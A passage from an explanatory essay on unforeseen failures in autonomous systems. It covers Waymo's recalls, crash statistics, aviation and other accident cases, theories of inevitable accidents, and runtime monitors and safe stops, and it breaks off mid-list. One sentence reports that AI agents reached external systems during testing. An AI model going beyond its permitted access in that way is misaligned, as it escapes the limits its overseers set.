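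Waymo suspended its service in the city after the mayor demanded it, which limited the disruption but did not correct its cause. Koopman considers the power cut a warning of what could happen in a major earthquake, and proposes a full rehearsal on the streets. American rules already require airports to hold a similar full-scale emergency exercise every three years. A rehearsal can expose unwritten assumptions, such as that the telephone number for a hospital is correct. A rehearsal before the power cut might well have revealed that too few operators were available for a citywide outage.

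### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove into it.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect affected 3,791 vehicles, which might slow for flood water on faster roads but not stop. The engineers had therefore listed the hazard and built a way to detect it, but the car's response was inadequate. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why the software treated faster roads differently, but the reason may be that stopping on them is also dangerous.

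Waymo first responded, on the day of the incident, by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was likely. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the service in San Antonio was still suspended when Waymo announced the recall in May. Such restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flooded road, but they don't change what it does if it encounters one. A weather forecast would not predict flooding from a burst water main, for instance. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

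### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars entered closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times, and the company's countermeasures failed repeatedly. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The others come from Rivers and from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Both summarise Waymo's filing of November 2026.

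| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures |
| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
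| 9 November | 3 | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then stopped freeway driving nationwide |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard. The second explanation resembles the school bus defect, because in both cases a rule meant to prevent one problem overrode a more important rule.

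The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The eight incidents in October and early November show that the fix was insufficient, but it is unknown whether it reduced the incident rate, because Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period.

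Each response may have dealt mainly with the kinds of closure that had just caused trouble. *Tiền Phong* describes autumn closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The recall notices describe nearly the same defect, but if engineers group incidents by whether the same fix would resolve them, at least some of these were new kinds of surprise. A company that filed all 24 incidents under "closed lane" would conclude too early that it understood the problem.

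The incidents also came in clusters. Fifteen of the 24 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. One would expect such clusters if every car ran the same software and misread the same confusing arrangement of cones. If one human driver in 50 misreads a closure, the result is an occasional mistake, but when the software misreads it, car after car can enter until somebody intervenes.

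Rivers reports that on the day after the last three incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a rolling roadblock, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls being confused by his first one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. No public source shows whether Waymo's analysts had listed rolling roadblocks, but Californian drivers know them well, so the field knew about them.

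California's motor vehicle department then banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country soon afterwards. Its new recall, filed with the one for the hand-signal collision, covered all 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes in October and November. The Straits Times reports that the company was still working on a final remedy.

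In June, before the autumn incidents, Koopman criticised Waymo's repairs in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (Koopman, 2026). He questioned how well the company validates quick fixes, why it doesn't file a recall when it first makes such a fix, and whether other quick fixes have failed without reaching the news. The autumn incidents strengthen the first criticism, but the recall reports do not settle the other two.

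Restricting where a car may drive should be the most dependable kind of fix if the restriction covers the right places, since a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed lane there. Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November, but three cars drove into a construction zone three days later.

### Crash rates and failures without a crash

Waymo's main answer to its critics is that its cars crash much less than human drivers do. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) gives the company's figures as of June 2026: more than 170 million autonomous miles, with serious-injury crashes reduced by a factor of 13, or about 92%. By September, according to Rivers, Waymo was claiming a 95% reduction.

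These are the company's own comparisons, and Koopman's objections to simple human baselines apply to them. Even so, 170 million miles is enough to make a large difference in injuries easy to see, though not enough to say much about deaths. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 130 reported injuries and caused about two deaths over that distance.

A low crash rate is also compatible with poor performance in unusual conditions. Suppose a car crashes 95% less than a human in ordinary traffic but ten times as often in the 1% of miles where something odd is happening, and human drivers crash equally often in both. The car's overall rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is

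0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.15

The hypothetical fleet would still crash 85% less than human drivers. These numbers are invented, but according to GSMinfo, the San Francisco mayor's office similarly thinks that real robotaxis work well in normal conditions and break down in unusual ones.

These statistics leave out most of the failures above. A car that passes a school bus, drives through a construction zone or blocks an ambulance without hitting anyone adds miles to the safety record but no crash. According to GSMinfo, bus drivers in San Francisco recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University says such delays take an average of about 20 minutes to resolve.

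Waymo counted losses, such as serious injuries, while the California regulator acted on a hazard, a car at speed where people were working. Both can be right, because a regulator that waited for the first injury would learn about the hazard too late, while one that looked only at hazards might ban cars that prevent many more injuries than they cause.

Crash counts can also obscure how carefully a car was driving. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened Investigation PE26001 to find out whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Analysts would certainly have listed a child stepping into the road as a hazard, but it is harder to decide how slowly a car should pass a school before any child steps out.

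### Uber, Cruise, Boeing and Amazon

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an other object, and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was the remaining protection, was looking at her phone.

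In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, an accident that Koopman and Widen discuss. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent later concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It therefore applied a rule to pull over, which is sensible after a minor side impact, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, but Yoshida notes that the company had ended its operations by the end of 2024, so there was little opportunity to see whether the fix worked.

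The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the clearest example of a hazard that engineers assessed and misjudged. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could automatically push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had considered unintended activation and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure, which sets off several other warnings at the same time, so the test pilots faced a much simpler problem than the pilots in the accidents.

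The first accident, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. Boeing and the US aviation regulator responded by reminding pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Less than five months later, the second accident killed 157 people in Ethiopia. The reminder had relied on the same assumption about pilots that had failed in the original analysis. Waymo made a similar assumption when it relied on its remote assistant in Austin, though the consequences were far milder.

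Two Amazon delivery drones crashed in light rain at a test range in Oregon in December 2024, shortly after the model had entered service elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in 2025, from NTSB records, that false lidar readings had indicated that the drones were on the ground, and the software shut off their motors in the air. An earlier model had physical switches that confirmed a landing. Amazon denied that removing the switches had caused the crashes. The error closely resembles the presumed cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss 25 years earlier, so this type of failure was already well known to the field.

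Software that doesn't control a vehicle has failed in comparable ways. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached external systems during testing.

### Which kind of surprise each case was

The author sorted the cases below using public filings, investigators' reports and press accounts, because the companies' internal analyses are mostly unpublished. Even a small detail from one of those analyses could move a case to another row.

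| Kind of surprise | Cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard apparently never listed | Uber in Tempe; possibly the rolling roadblock | Uber's design made no provision for the pedestrian's behaviour; no public evidence of a rule for roadblocks |
| Hazard listed but misjudged | Flooded roads; closed freeway lanes; the Austin bus in January 2026; MCAS | The designers had provided a response, but it was too weak or relied on a person who responded wrongly |
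| New combination | School buses after the August 2025 release; Cruise; probably Amazon's drones | Familiar rules or conditions interacted in a way that caused the failure |
| Failure of a whole fleet at once | San Francisco power cut | One event affected hundreds of cars and overloaded the operators they shared |

Some cases fit more than one row. The closed lanes involved a combination, because two rules conflicted, and the clusters of incidents suggest a smaller version of the fleet failure. The school bus defect was also present in every car with the August software, although the cars encountered school buses one at a time.

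The first row contains only two cases, and neither hazard would have surprised the field as a whole. This is weak evidence about how common surprising hazards are, because investigators and journalists tend to describe failures in familiar terms, and the cases were chosen for their good records. It does suggest that a longer list of hazards would have prevented only some of these failures. For the floods, the bus in January and MCAS, the missing step was to test whether the planned response would work under realistic conditions, including how the people it depended on would behave.

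## Whether unforeseen failures are inevitable

At least some people who work on autonomous systems would not have been surprised by most of the failures in service. Several writers still argue that some failures will escape any analysis, however skilled the analysts are. They give different reasons, and each reason has met a serious objection.

### What "inevitable" does and doesn't imply

After an accident, someone usually says that nobody can foresee everything. Literally, this means that a failure nobody listed will eventually happen somewhere. A company may say it to suggest that nobody could have foreseen the failure that just happened, and an opponent may say it to argue that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

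The literal claim is often true simply because a fleet drives so far. If harmful events that nobody foresaw occur at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of at least one in m miles is

1 − e^(−rm)

| Rate of unforeseen harmful events | Miles driven | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 million miles | 200 million | 2 | 86% |
| One per billion miles | 200 million | 0.2 | 18% |
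| One per billion miles | 2 billion | 2 | 86% |
| One per million miles | 200,000 | 0.2 | 18% |

Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that rate 200 million miles would take just under two years. A fleet ten times safer reaches the same 86% if it drives ten times as far. The small test fleet in the last row is a thousand times more dangerous than the fleet in the row above, but it will probably finish its 200,000 miles without an event.

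Whether one event per 100 million miles is tolerable depends on how severe the events are, which the 86% figure does not take into account. Hardly anyone would object if each event only dented a bumper. But if each one killed somebody, these events alone would nearly match the 2013 death rate on American roads, and deaths from foreseen failures would add to that.

Even if every list of hazards has gaps, each hazard may appear on at least one list, so the gaps do not show that any particular failure was unforeseeable. In Sulaman and Beer's work on a braking system, for example, one analyst foresaw eight hazards that the other missed.

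### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known argument for inevitability after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In outline, it runs:

1. Any large system always contains small faults that its operators tolerate, such as sticking valves and obscured warning lights.
2. In a *complex* system, the parts can affect one another in so many unplanned ways that nobody can list every harmful combination of these faults.
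3. In a *tightly coupled* system, a disturbance spreads faster than people can understand and stop it.
4. Therefore a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident that nobody foresaw.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) summarises Perrow's account of Three Mile Island. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves controlling the flow of cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light indicating this. A relief valve then stuck, but another light showed that it had worked. Each fault was unremarkable, but the controllers could not make sense of them together in time. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

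Such accidents would be hard to prevent one by one. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has a billion harmful combinations of small faults, each with a one-in-ten-billion chance of occurring in a given year. The plant would have an accident about once a decade, almost certainly from a different combination each time. Engineers who eliminated the combination behind the last accident would remove a billionth of the risk.

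By "normal" Perrow meant inevitable, not common. He didn't count the Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl disasters as normal accidents.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow's theory doesn't match the record. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing in the lowest part of his chart, although manufacturing includes oil refineries and chemical plants with high accident rates. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

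A defender of Perrow's theory can answer part of this criticism. The theory concerns only one kind of accident, so the many ordinary accidents in a refinery don't contradict it. People also take more care with nuclear weapons than with most machines, which could hide the effect of a dangerous design.

The criticism is stronger when applied to designs rather than industries. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes. This supports Perrow's view of what makes a system dangerous but undermines his pessimism, because engineers can often choose a different design.

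Perrow doubted that safety measures would help, because they add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that added devices and backups make a system more complex. But they argue that engineers can also make a system simpler, for example by replacing a hazardous material or using connectors that fit together only one way. Simpler designs are usually somewhat less efficient, so Perrow's warning still applies to a company that won't accept that loss. The San Francisco power cut is a fair example, since Waymo's cars all depended on one pool of operators.

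Researchers could test Perrow's theory by having engineers rate designs for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records. If designs rated high on both had no more accidents from combinations of small faults than other designs did over the same amount of operation, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Perrow called for tests on systems he hadn't used to develop it.

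### Organisations with few accidents, and Leveson's reply

In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They found that people in these *high-reliability organisations* worried constantly about failure, distrusted simple explanations, paid close attention to daily operations, prepared to recover from mistakes and deferred to experience. They concluded that other organisations could avoid system accidents by behaving the same way.

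High-reliability researchers chose to study organisations with good records, and others with the same habits may have had accidents. Roberts also defines high reliability very loosely, counting any organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues point out that where an accident is possible every second, a plant that exploded once a day would qualify, because it would have avoided 86,399 other explosions that day.

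The organisations were unusual in other ways. Their staff understood the technical details of their equipment nearly completely, and the equipment changed slowly. A carrier in peacetime could also cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. A robotaxi company changes its software often and loses money whenever its cars stop. The habits may still help such a company, but the carriers provide little evidence of how much.

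High-reliability research does not refute Perrow. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best of these organisations as "nearly error free", but a single error in the right place could still cause the kind of accident Perrow considers inevitable. The research addresses how often accidents happen, which matters more to most people than whether one ever will.

Leveson and her colleagues have a reply to Perrow that doesn't rely on exceptional organisations. They accept that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents. Some protections also work whatever the cause, so a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink.

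The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the best evidence for this view. It addresses one hazard, flooding, by protecting the hull and the systems the crew would need to recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that the Navy lost no submarine through a failure of hull integrity in the programme's first 45 years. The Navy did have losses in other areas, where it used ordinary safety methods.

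A flooding submarine is an easier case than a driverless taxi, because almost everyone agrees on the hazard and few other goals conflict with preventing it. With a taxi, the safeguard may also fail for the same reason as the system it protects. For example, a rule to keep two metres away from every pedestrian can't protect a pedestrian the software hasn't detected. Evidence against Leveson's view would include a run of serious accidents from hazards missing from carefully written short lists, or accidents that happened despite safeguards meant to work whatever the cause.

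### Downer's epistemic accidents

Downer accepts that Perrow's normal accidents exist, but argues that a single part can also fail in a way nobody could have predicted. He calls these failures *epistemic accidents*, meaning that they come from the limits of engineering knowledge:

1. Engineers can't reproduce every real condition in a test, so they have to choose the conditions that matter.
2. They make this choice using theories about how the machine could fail.
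3. A theory can have good evidence behind it and still be wrong. A test based on that theory may then leave out the very condition that would expose the mistake.
4. Therefore some mistakes will come to light only in operation.

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels separated by straps, so that a tear would open only one panel. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches as a safety margin.

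Boeing's engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. The skin opened safely. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design-life goal, without producing a major crack. But that fuselage was new, dry and properly bonded. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air, and gaps in its bonding had let salt water between the metal sheets. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

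Critics can reasonably call this accident foreseeable. The industry knew that some early 737s had imperfections that caused their skin to crack, and investigators criticised the airline's maintenance programme. Downer replies that engineers had good reason to think cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. Inspectors who believed this could have seen the cracks without recognising the danger.

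Downer also says that his argument doesn't depend on the Aloha case. He reasons that if some accidents result from mistaken beliefs, and even the best knowledge is uncertain, then epistemic accidents must exist. This doesn't follow, because an uncertain belief may turn out to be true, and a generous safety margin can make a false one harmless. His argument shows that such accidents are possible, and the Aloha case, if he has read it correctly, shows that one has happened. Neither shows how often to expect them. Downer thinks that many accidents, perhaps most, come from avoidable organisational errors.

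Downer makes two claims that accident records could contradict. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, and to recur until someone finds the cause. In 1954, for example, metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet airliner, then a second one within four months because investigators had not worked out the cause of the first crash. His theory would look weak if mistaken engineering assumptions caused no more accidents in new designs than in old ones, or if investigators regularly found that a feasible test, chosen without hindsight, would have exposed the mistake.

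### Endless situations in a changing world

Koopman bases his argument more on the car's surroundings than on the car itself. Developers can train and test a car on only a finite sample of situations, but the number it could meet on the road is practically endless, so it will meet some they never covered. Many of these involve only familiar things. In one of his examples, a person stands with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

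One objection is that a limited set of responses can cover endless situations. A driver who sees something strange on the road can slow down without knowing what it is, and learned software also handles many situations that were missing from its training data. Koopman would answer that the software first has to detect that it needs help, and that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases. In the stop sign example, the car may recognise every object correctly and still choose the wrong response.

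Koopman also defines an edge case so broadly that no mistake could count as evidence against him. If an autonomous vehicle makes a mistake without an equipment defect, he says it has by definition encountered an edge case. His claim that the road has a heavy tail of rare situations is easier to test. If the rate of new kinds of surprise per mile fell steadily towards zero even as companies moved into new cities, the supply of surprises would not be endless in practice. Koopman doesn't demand that developers catch every case, only enough for people to accept the rest. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if they can do it at all.

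Even a list of failures that was complete at release might not stay complete, because roads, users and software all change afterwards. Waymo's school bus defect, for example, came from a software update.

People can also change a system without noticing. Leveson and colleagues cite a study of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where different people made decisions about the vessel, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision could seem reasonable to the person who made it, but nobody knew how the decisions would combine. Systems often drift like this, with small changes reducing the safety margin until a minor deviation is enough to cause a disaster.

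A company can reduce this risk by repeating its analysis after each change, or by changing very little. Air traffic control stayed almost the same for 30 years, which helped keep it safe but also led to congestion. A robotaxi company could stop updating its software, but the roads and its competitors' cars would still change. The argument from change would be much weaker if failures were no more common after updates and moves to new cities than during long stable periods.

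### Precedents and hindsight

Even if some unforeseen failure is inevitable, the one that happens may have been easy to foresee. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that people had missed or ignored warnings before each one. He called such disasters failures of foresight.

The chemical and oil industries provide two clear cases. Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, describe accidents that were missing from the safety reports of the sites where they happened:

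| Site | Worst case in the safety report | What happened | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser factory, Toulouse, 2001 | Fire in stored ammonium nitrate | Explosion that killed 30 people | Many severe explosions decades earlier |
| Oil depot, Buncefield, England, 2005 | Pool of burning petrol | Explosion of a cloud of fuel vapour, with £1 billion of damage | Similar explosions at oil depots about every five years since the mid-1960s |

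Accidents of both kinds were already known in the field, but the analysts didn't know about them. Paltrinieri, Dechy and Salzano blame this on low awareness of emerging risks, a lack of knowledge about related events, and analysis techniques that didn't lead people to the right scenarios. *Atypical Accident Scenarios* proposes a procedure that adds a search of past accidents and research to the usual analysis. When applied to a depot like Buncefield, the procedure identified fuel spilling from an overfilled tank and breaking into droplets. Its developers had already studied Buncefield, so this result is weak evidence that the procedure works.

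A better test involved pipelines that carry captured carbon dioxide, a technology with little operating history. The procedure led analysts to consider a slow leak in which the gas, which is heavier than air, collects near the ground and can suffocate people. They identified this hazard from existing research, without needing a fatal accident to reveal it. Paltrinieri and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some hazards of new technologies may remain hidden until the first accident.

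Precedents don't always show that an accident was foreseeable, because hindsight makes the relevant warning stand out from all the others. According to Dulac and colleagues, the Space Shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, each allowing flights despite a potential problem that nobody had fully resolved. The Shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components, and whichever one failed, an investigator would have had a good chance of finding a waiver and concluding that NASA had ignored a warning. But before the accident, NASA would have had to pick out the right waiver from thousands.

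A fair judgement of whether a failure was foreseeable depends on what distinguished the warning at the time. Before Buncefield, there had been accidents at the same kind of site with the same kind of explosion, which was worse than anything in the safety report. A short search of accident records would have found them. A single loose rivet in an airline's maintenance log would be much weaker evidence, because most loose rivets don't lead to disasters.

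By this standard, even Three Mile Island looks less like a normal accident. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators there also misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned about the problem before the accident in Pennsylvania. Nobody had predicted the exact sequence with the filter and the hanging tag, but its most dangerous part had already happened at Davis-Besse.

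An accident can also have precedents even when the combination of failures that caused it is new. Paltrinieri (2012), in *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, attributes atypical accidents to a series of failures at different levels of risk management rather than to one uncommon event, and says that foreseeing these combinations has been a major challenge. An investigator may therefore be right to call an explosion foreseeable even if the company is right that nobody could have predicted the combination of failures that led to it. The company could still have guarded against the explosion.

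### When learning outpaces surprise

Civil aviation has an excellent safety record even though its engineers face all the problems that Perrow and Downer describe. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer treats this as a puzzle, because tests and models should not be enough to achieve such reliability. In his earlier paper, he gives much of the credit to experience. Manufacturers learned from hundreds of accidents and changed their designs slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful. For example, they were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, partly because they would have lost the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium ages.

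Aviation can become safer even if new designs keep introducing unforeseen failures. Suppose fixes remove 10% of the accident rate per flight each year, and new designs then add 3% to what is left. After 30 years, the rate has fallen by about 90%. If traffic grows by 5% a year, it more than quadruples over that time, but the annual number of accidents still falls by more than half. If new designs added 15% a year instead, the accident rate would nearly triple despite the fixes.

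Robotaxi companies have the advantage that a single update can correct every car within weeks. But they also change their software and enter new cities far more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft, so it isn't clear which of the two numbers would be larger for them. The repeated failures of Waymo's fixes for closed freeway lanes suggest that 10% isn't guaranteed either. Koopman adds that aviation would never have become so safe if the industry had only fixed problems after they caused crashes.

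Learning from accidents also requires people to survive them and be willing to continue. *Organizing for Reliability* traces early reliability research partly to interest in groups for which "the first error was the last trial". If an accident in such a system is inevitable, that alone may make the risk unacceptable. Perrow argued for this reason that nobody should build technologies whose accidents would be catastrophic.

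Most robotaxi failures are not of this kind, but the average death rate can hide the difference. A rate of one death per 100 million miles could come from a thousand separate fatal crashes over 100 billion miles, or from a single defect that kills a thousand people in one day over the same distance. Engineers would have many chances to learn from separate crashes before the total grew large, but they might have no chance to learn from a defect shared by every car before it killed that many people.

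## Protection against failures nobody listed

An electrician can fit a fuse without predicting where a fault will occur, because the fuse cuts the current whether the fault is in the kettle or in the wall. Autonomous systems can also have safeguards that don't depend on predicting the specific fault. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) proposes design principles for systems that have to react to events their developers did not predict. Few of the available safeguards are as simple as a fuse, because most work only if the software or a person notices that something is wrong.

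### Limits on where and when the system operates

Restrictions like those Waymo placed on freeway driving also protect against failures nobody has listed. If, to use invented figures, a fleet drives a fifth of its miles at night but has half of its unforeseen harmful events then, suspending night service would halve those events and remove a fifth of the miles. The company wouldn't need to know why nights are worse, as long as it could tell from its logs that they are.

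However, engineers draw these limits around dangers they already know. They can exclude night, snow and freeways, but nobody can predict at which intersections a lorry will hide a police officer. Most of Waymo's failures in service happened on roads where the company had chosen to operate.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a system while it operates. Many monitors are designed to detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a monitor for drones that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The network reconstructs familiar data well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

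The researchers trained the network on 17,191 short windows of normal flight data and set the alarm at an error of 0.3. They averaged the error over four consecutive windows so that a brief spike would not set it off. At that threshold, the monitor still flagged 39 windows of normal flight, about 0.2%. A taxi monitor that checked once a second and had the same false alarm rate would raise a false alarm about every seven minutes on average. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real problems.

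Some new situations are also much easier to detect than others. Koopman imagines a car trained on dry and wet roads. A frozen road is easier to recognize as new because it is far from both groups of data, whereas a damp road lies between them and the software may treat it as dry.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied a similar problem in image recognition. An object that belongs to none of the categories in the training data can resemble one so closely that the software accepts it with high confidence. For example, the software might classify a mobility scooter as a motorcycle. They found this weakness in many detectors that compare a single score with a threshold, and a more powerful network could make it worse. Their alternative checks whether there is enough evidence for the category the software has chosen.

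*A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticises earlier driving research for testing a narrow range of detectors under limited conditions. Published results are therefore a poor guide to how often a robotaxi's monitor would notice something new on a real street.

### When the inputs look normal

A failure can also leave every input looking ordinary. Suppose a taxi's brakes normally slow it by 3 m/s² at 30% of full pressure, and a fault reduces this to 2 m/s². Both values occur every day, so a monitor that checks the range of readings would miss the fault, which changes only the relationship between pressure and deceleration. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Cyber-Physical Systems using Statistical Conformance*, considered a medical case, insulin cartridge errors that an artificial pancreas had not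 encountered before.

*Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, uses "unknown unknown" only for failures like these, which is narrower than the usual meaning. A flooded road changes the camera image, so it would count as a conventional anomaly even if no engineer had thought of floods.

PaperNotes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a summary of the paper, explains the proposed detector, SPIE-AD. It assumes that the sensor readings X follow an equation of the form

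dX/dt = f(X, ω, t)

where ω is a small set of coefficients, such as the one linking brake pressure to deceleration. The detector works as follows:

1. Engineers divide a record of normal operation into windows, and the program estimates ω for each one.
2. The program uses other normal windows to work out how much ω usually varies, and sets a range that should include a chosen share of them, say 95%.
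3. In operation, the program keeps re-estimating ω and raises an alarm when the result falls outside the range.

The detector works without examples of failures. But with a 95% range, about one normal window in 20 could cause a false alarm, and with a wider range it would miss smaller changes.

The researchers built eight benchmarks in which the training data contain conventional anomalies but none of the unknown unknowns. Six are simulated, two each for drones, an aircraft and automated insulin delivery. The other two use real recordings, one of a blocked drug-delivery tube and one of epileptic seizures. SPIE-AD outperformed the competing methods on all eight, and on six further datasets of real anomalies. PaperNotes gives F1 scores for six of the benchmarks. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of events detected, and a perfect score is 100.

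| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Drone (UAVEMA) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Drone (UAVSimG) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Aircraft (F8Stuck) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Insulin delivery (AIDCartridge) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked tube, real recording | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures, real recording | 69.0 | 33.1 |

Many earlier detectors scored high because of two generous evaluation practices. The first, *point adjustment*, gives a detector credit for a whole fault episode even if it notices the fault only in the last second, when a car might already have crashed. The second is choosing the alarm threshold using the test data and its answers. The researchers found that with both practices, even a simple program with no training could match or beat the established methods.

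The method's scores fall sharply on the real recordings. An F1 score of 70 could mean that three alarms in ten are false and three events in ten go undetected. None of the eight benchmarks involves a road vehicle. The method also requires a system that follows fairly simple equations, which can describe brakes and insulin but not the meaning of a police officer's raised hand. It is therefore more promising for mechanical and medical faults than for the misread situations behind most of Waymo's recalls.

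### The safe stop

After an alarm, the system has to respond safely even though nobody knows what is wrong. A car usually does this by slowing down and stopping, preferably out of traffic. The usual term for the resulting state is a *minimal risk condition*, in which the risk is reduced but may not be zero.

A stopped car can itself be a hazard. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* lists risks that robotaxis impose on others, including stopping in a driving lane and blocking emergency vehicles, or blocking intersections during a power cut. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

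A monitor's false alarms can cause crashes. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops a car in a freeway lane once every 10,000 miles, and another driver hits the stationary car in one of every 100 such stops (invented figures). That adds one crash per million miles, more than half the average crash rate of American drivers. A team that makes its monitor more sensitive therefore has to count the harm from the extra stops, which is easy to forget if one group designs the monitor and another designs the stopping maneuver.

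Other machines may have no safe state to fall back on. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and an artificial pancreas can harm its user by continuing to deliver insulin or by stopping. These machines need a second system that can keep operating at a reduced level, ideally one different enough from the first that it won't fail for the same reason.

### Remote assistance

A car that has stopped because it can't interpret a scene can ask a person. In Koopman's view, robotaxis are not viable for general use without such help. He rejects the idea that remote assistants only give optional advice, because the car may act on an answer without any means of checking it. Four conditions have to hold:

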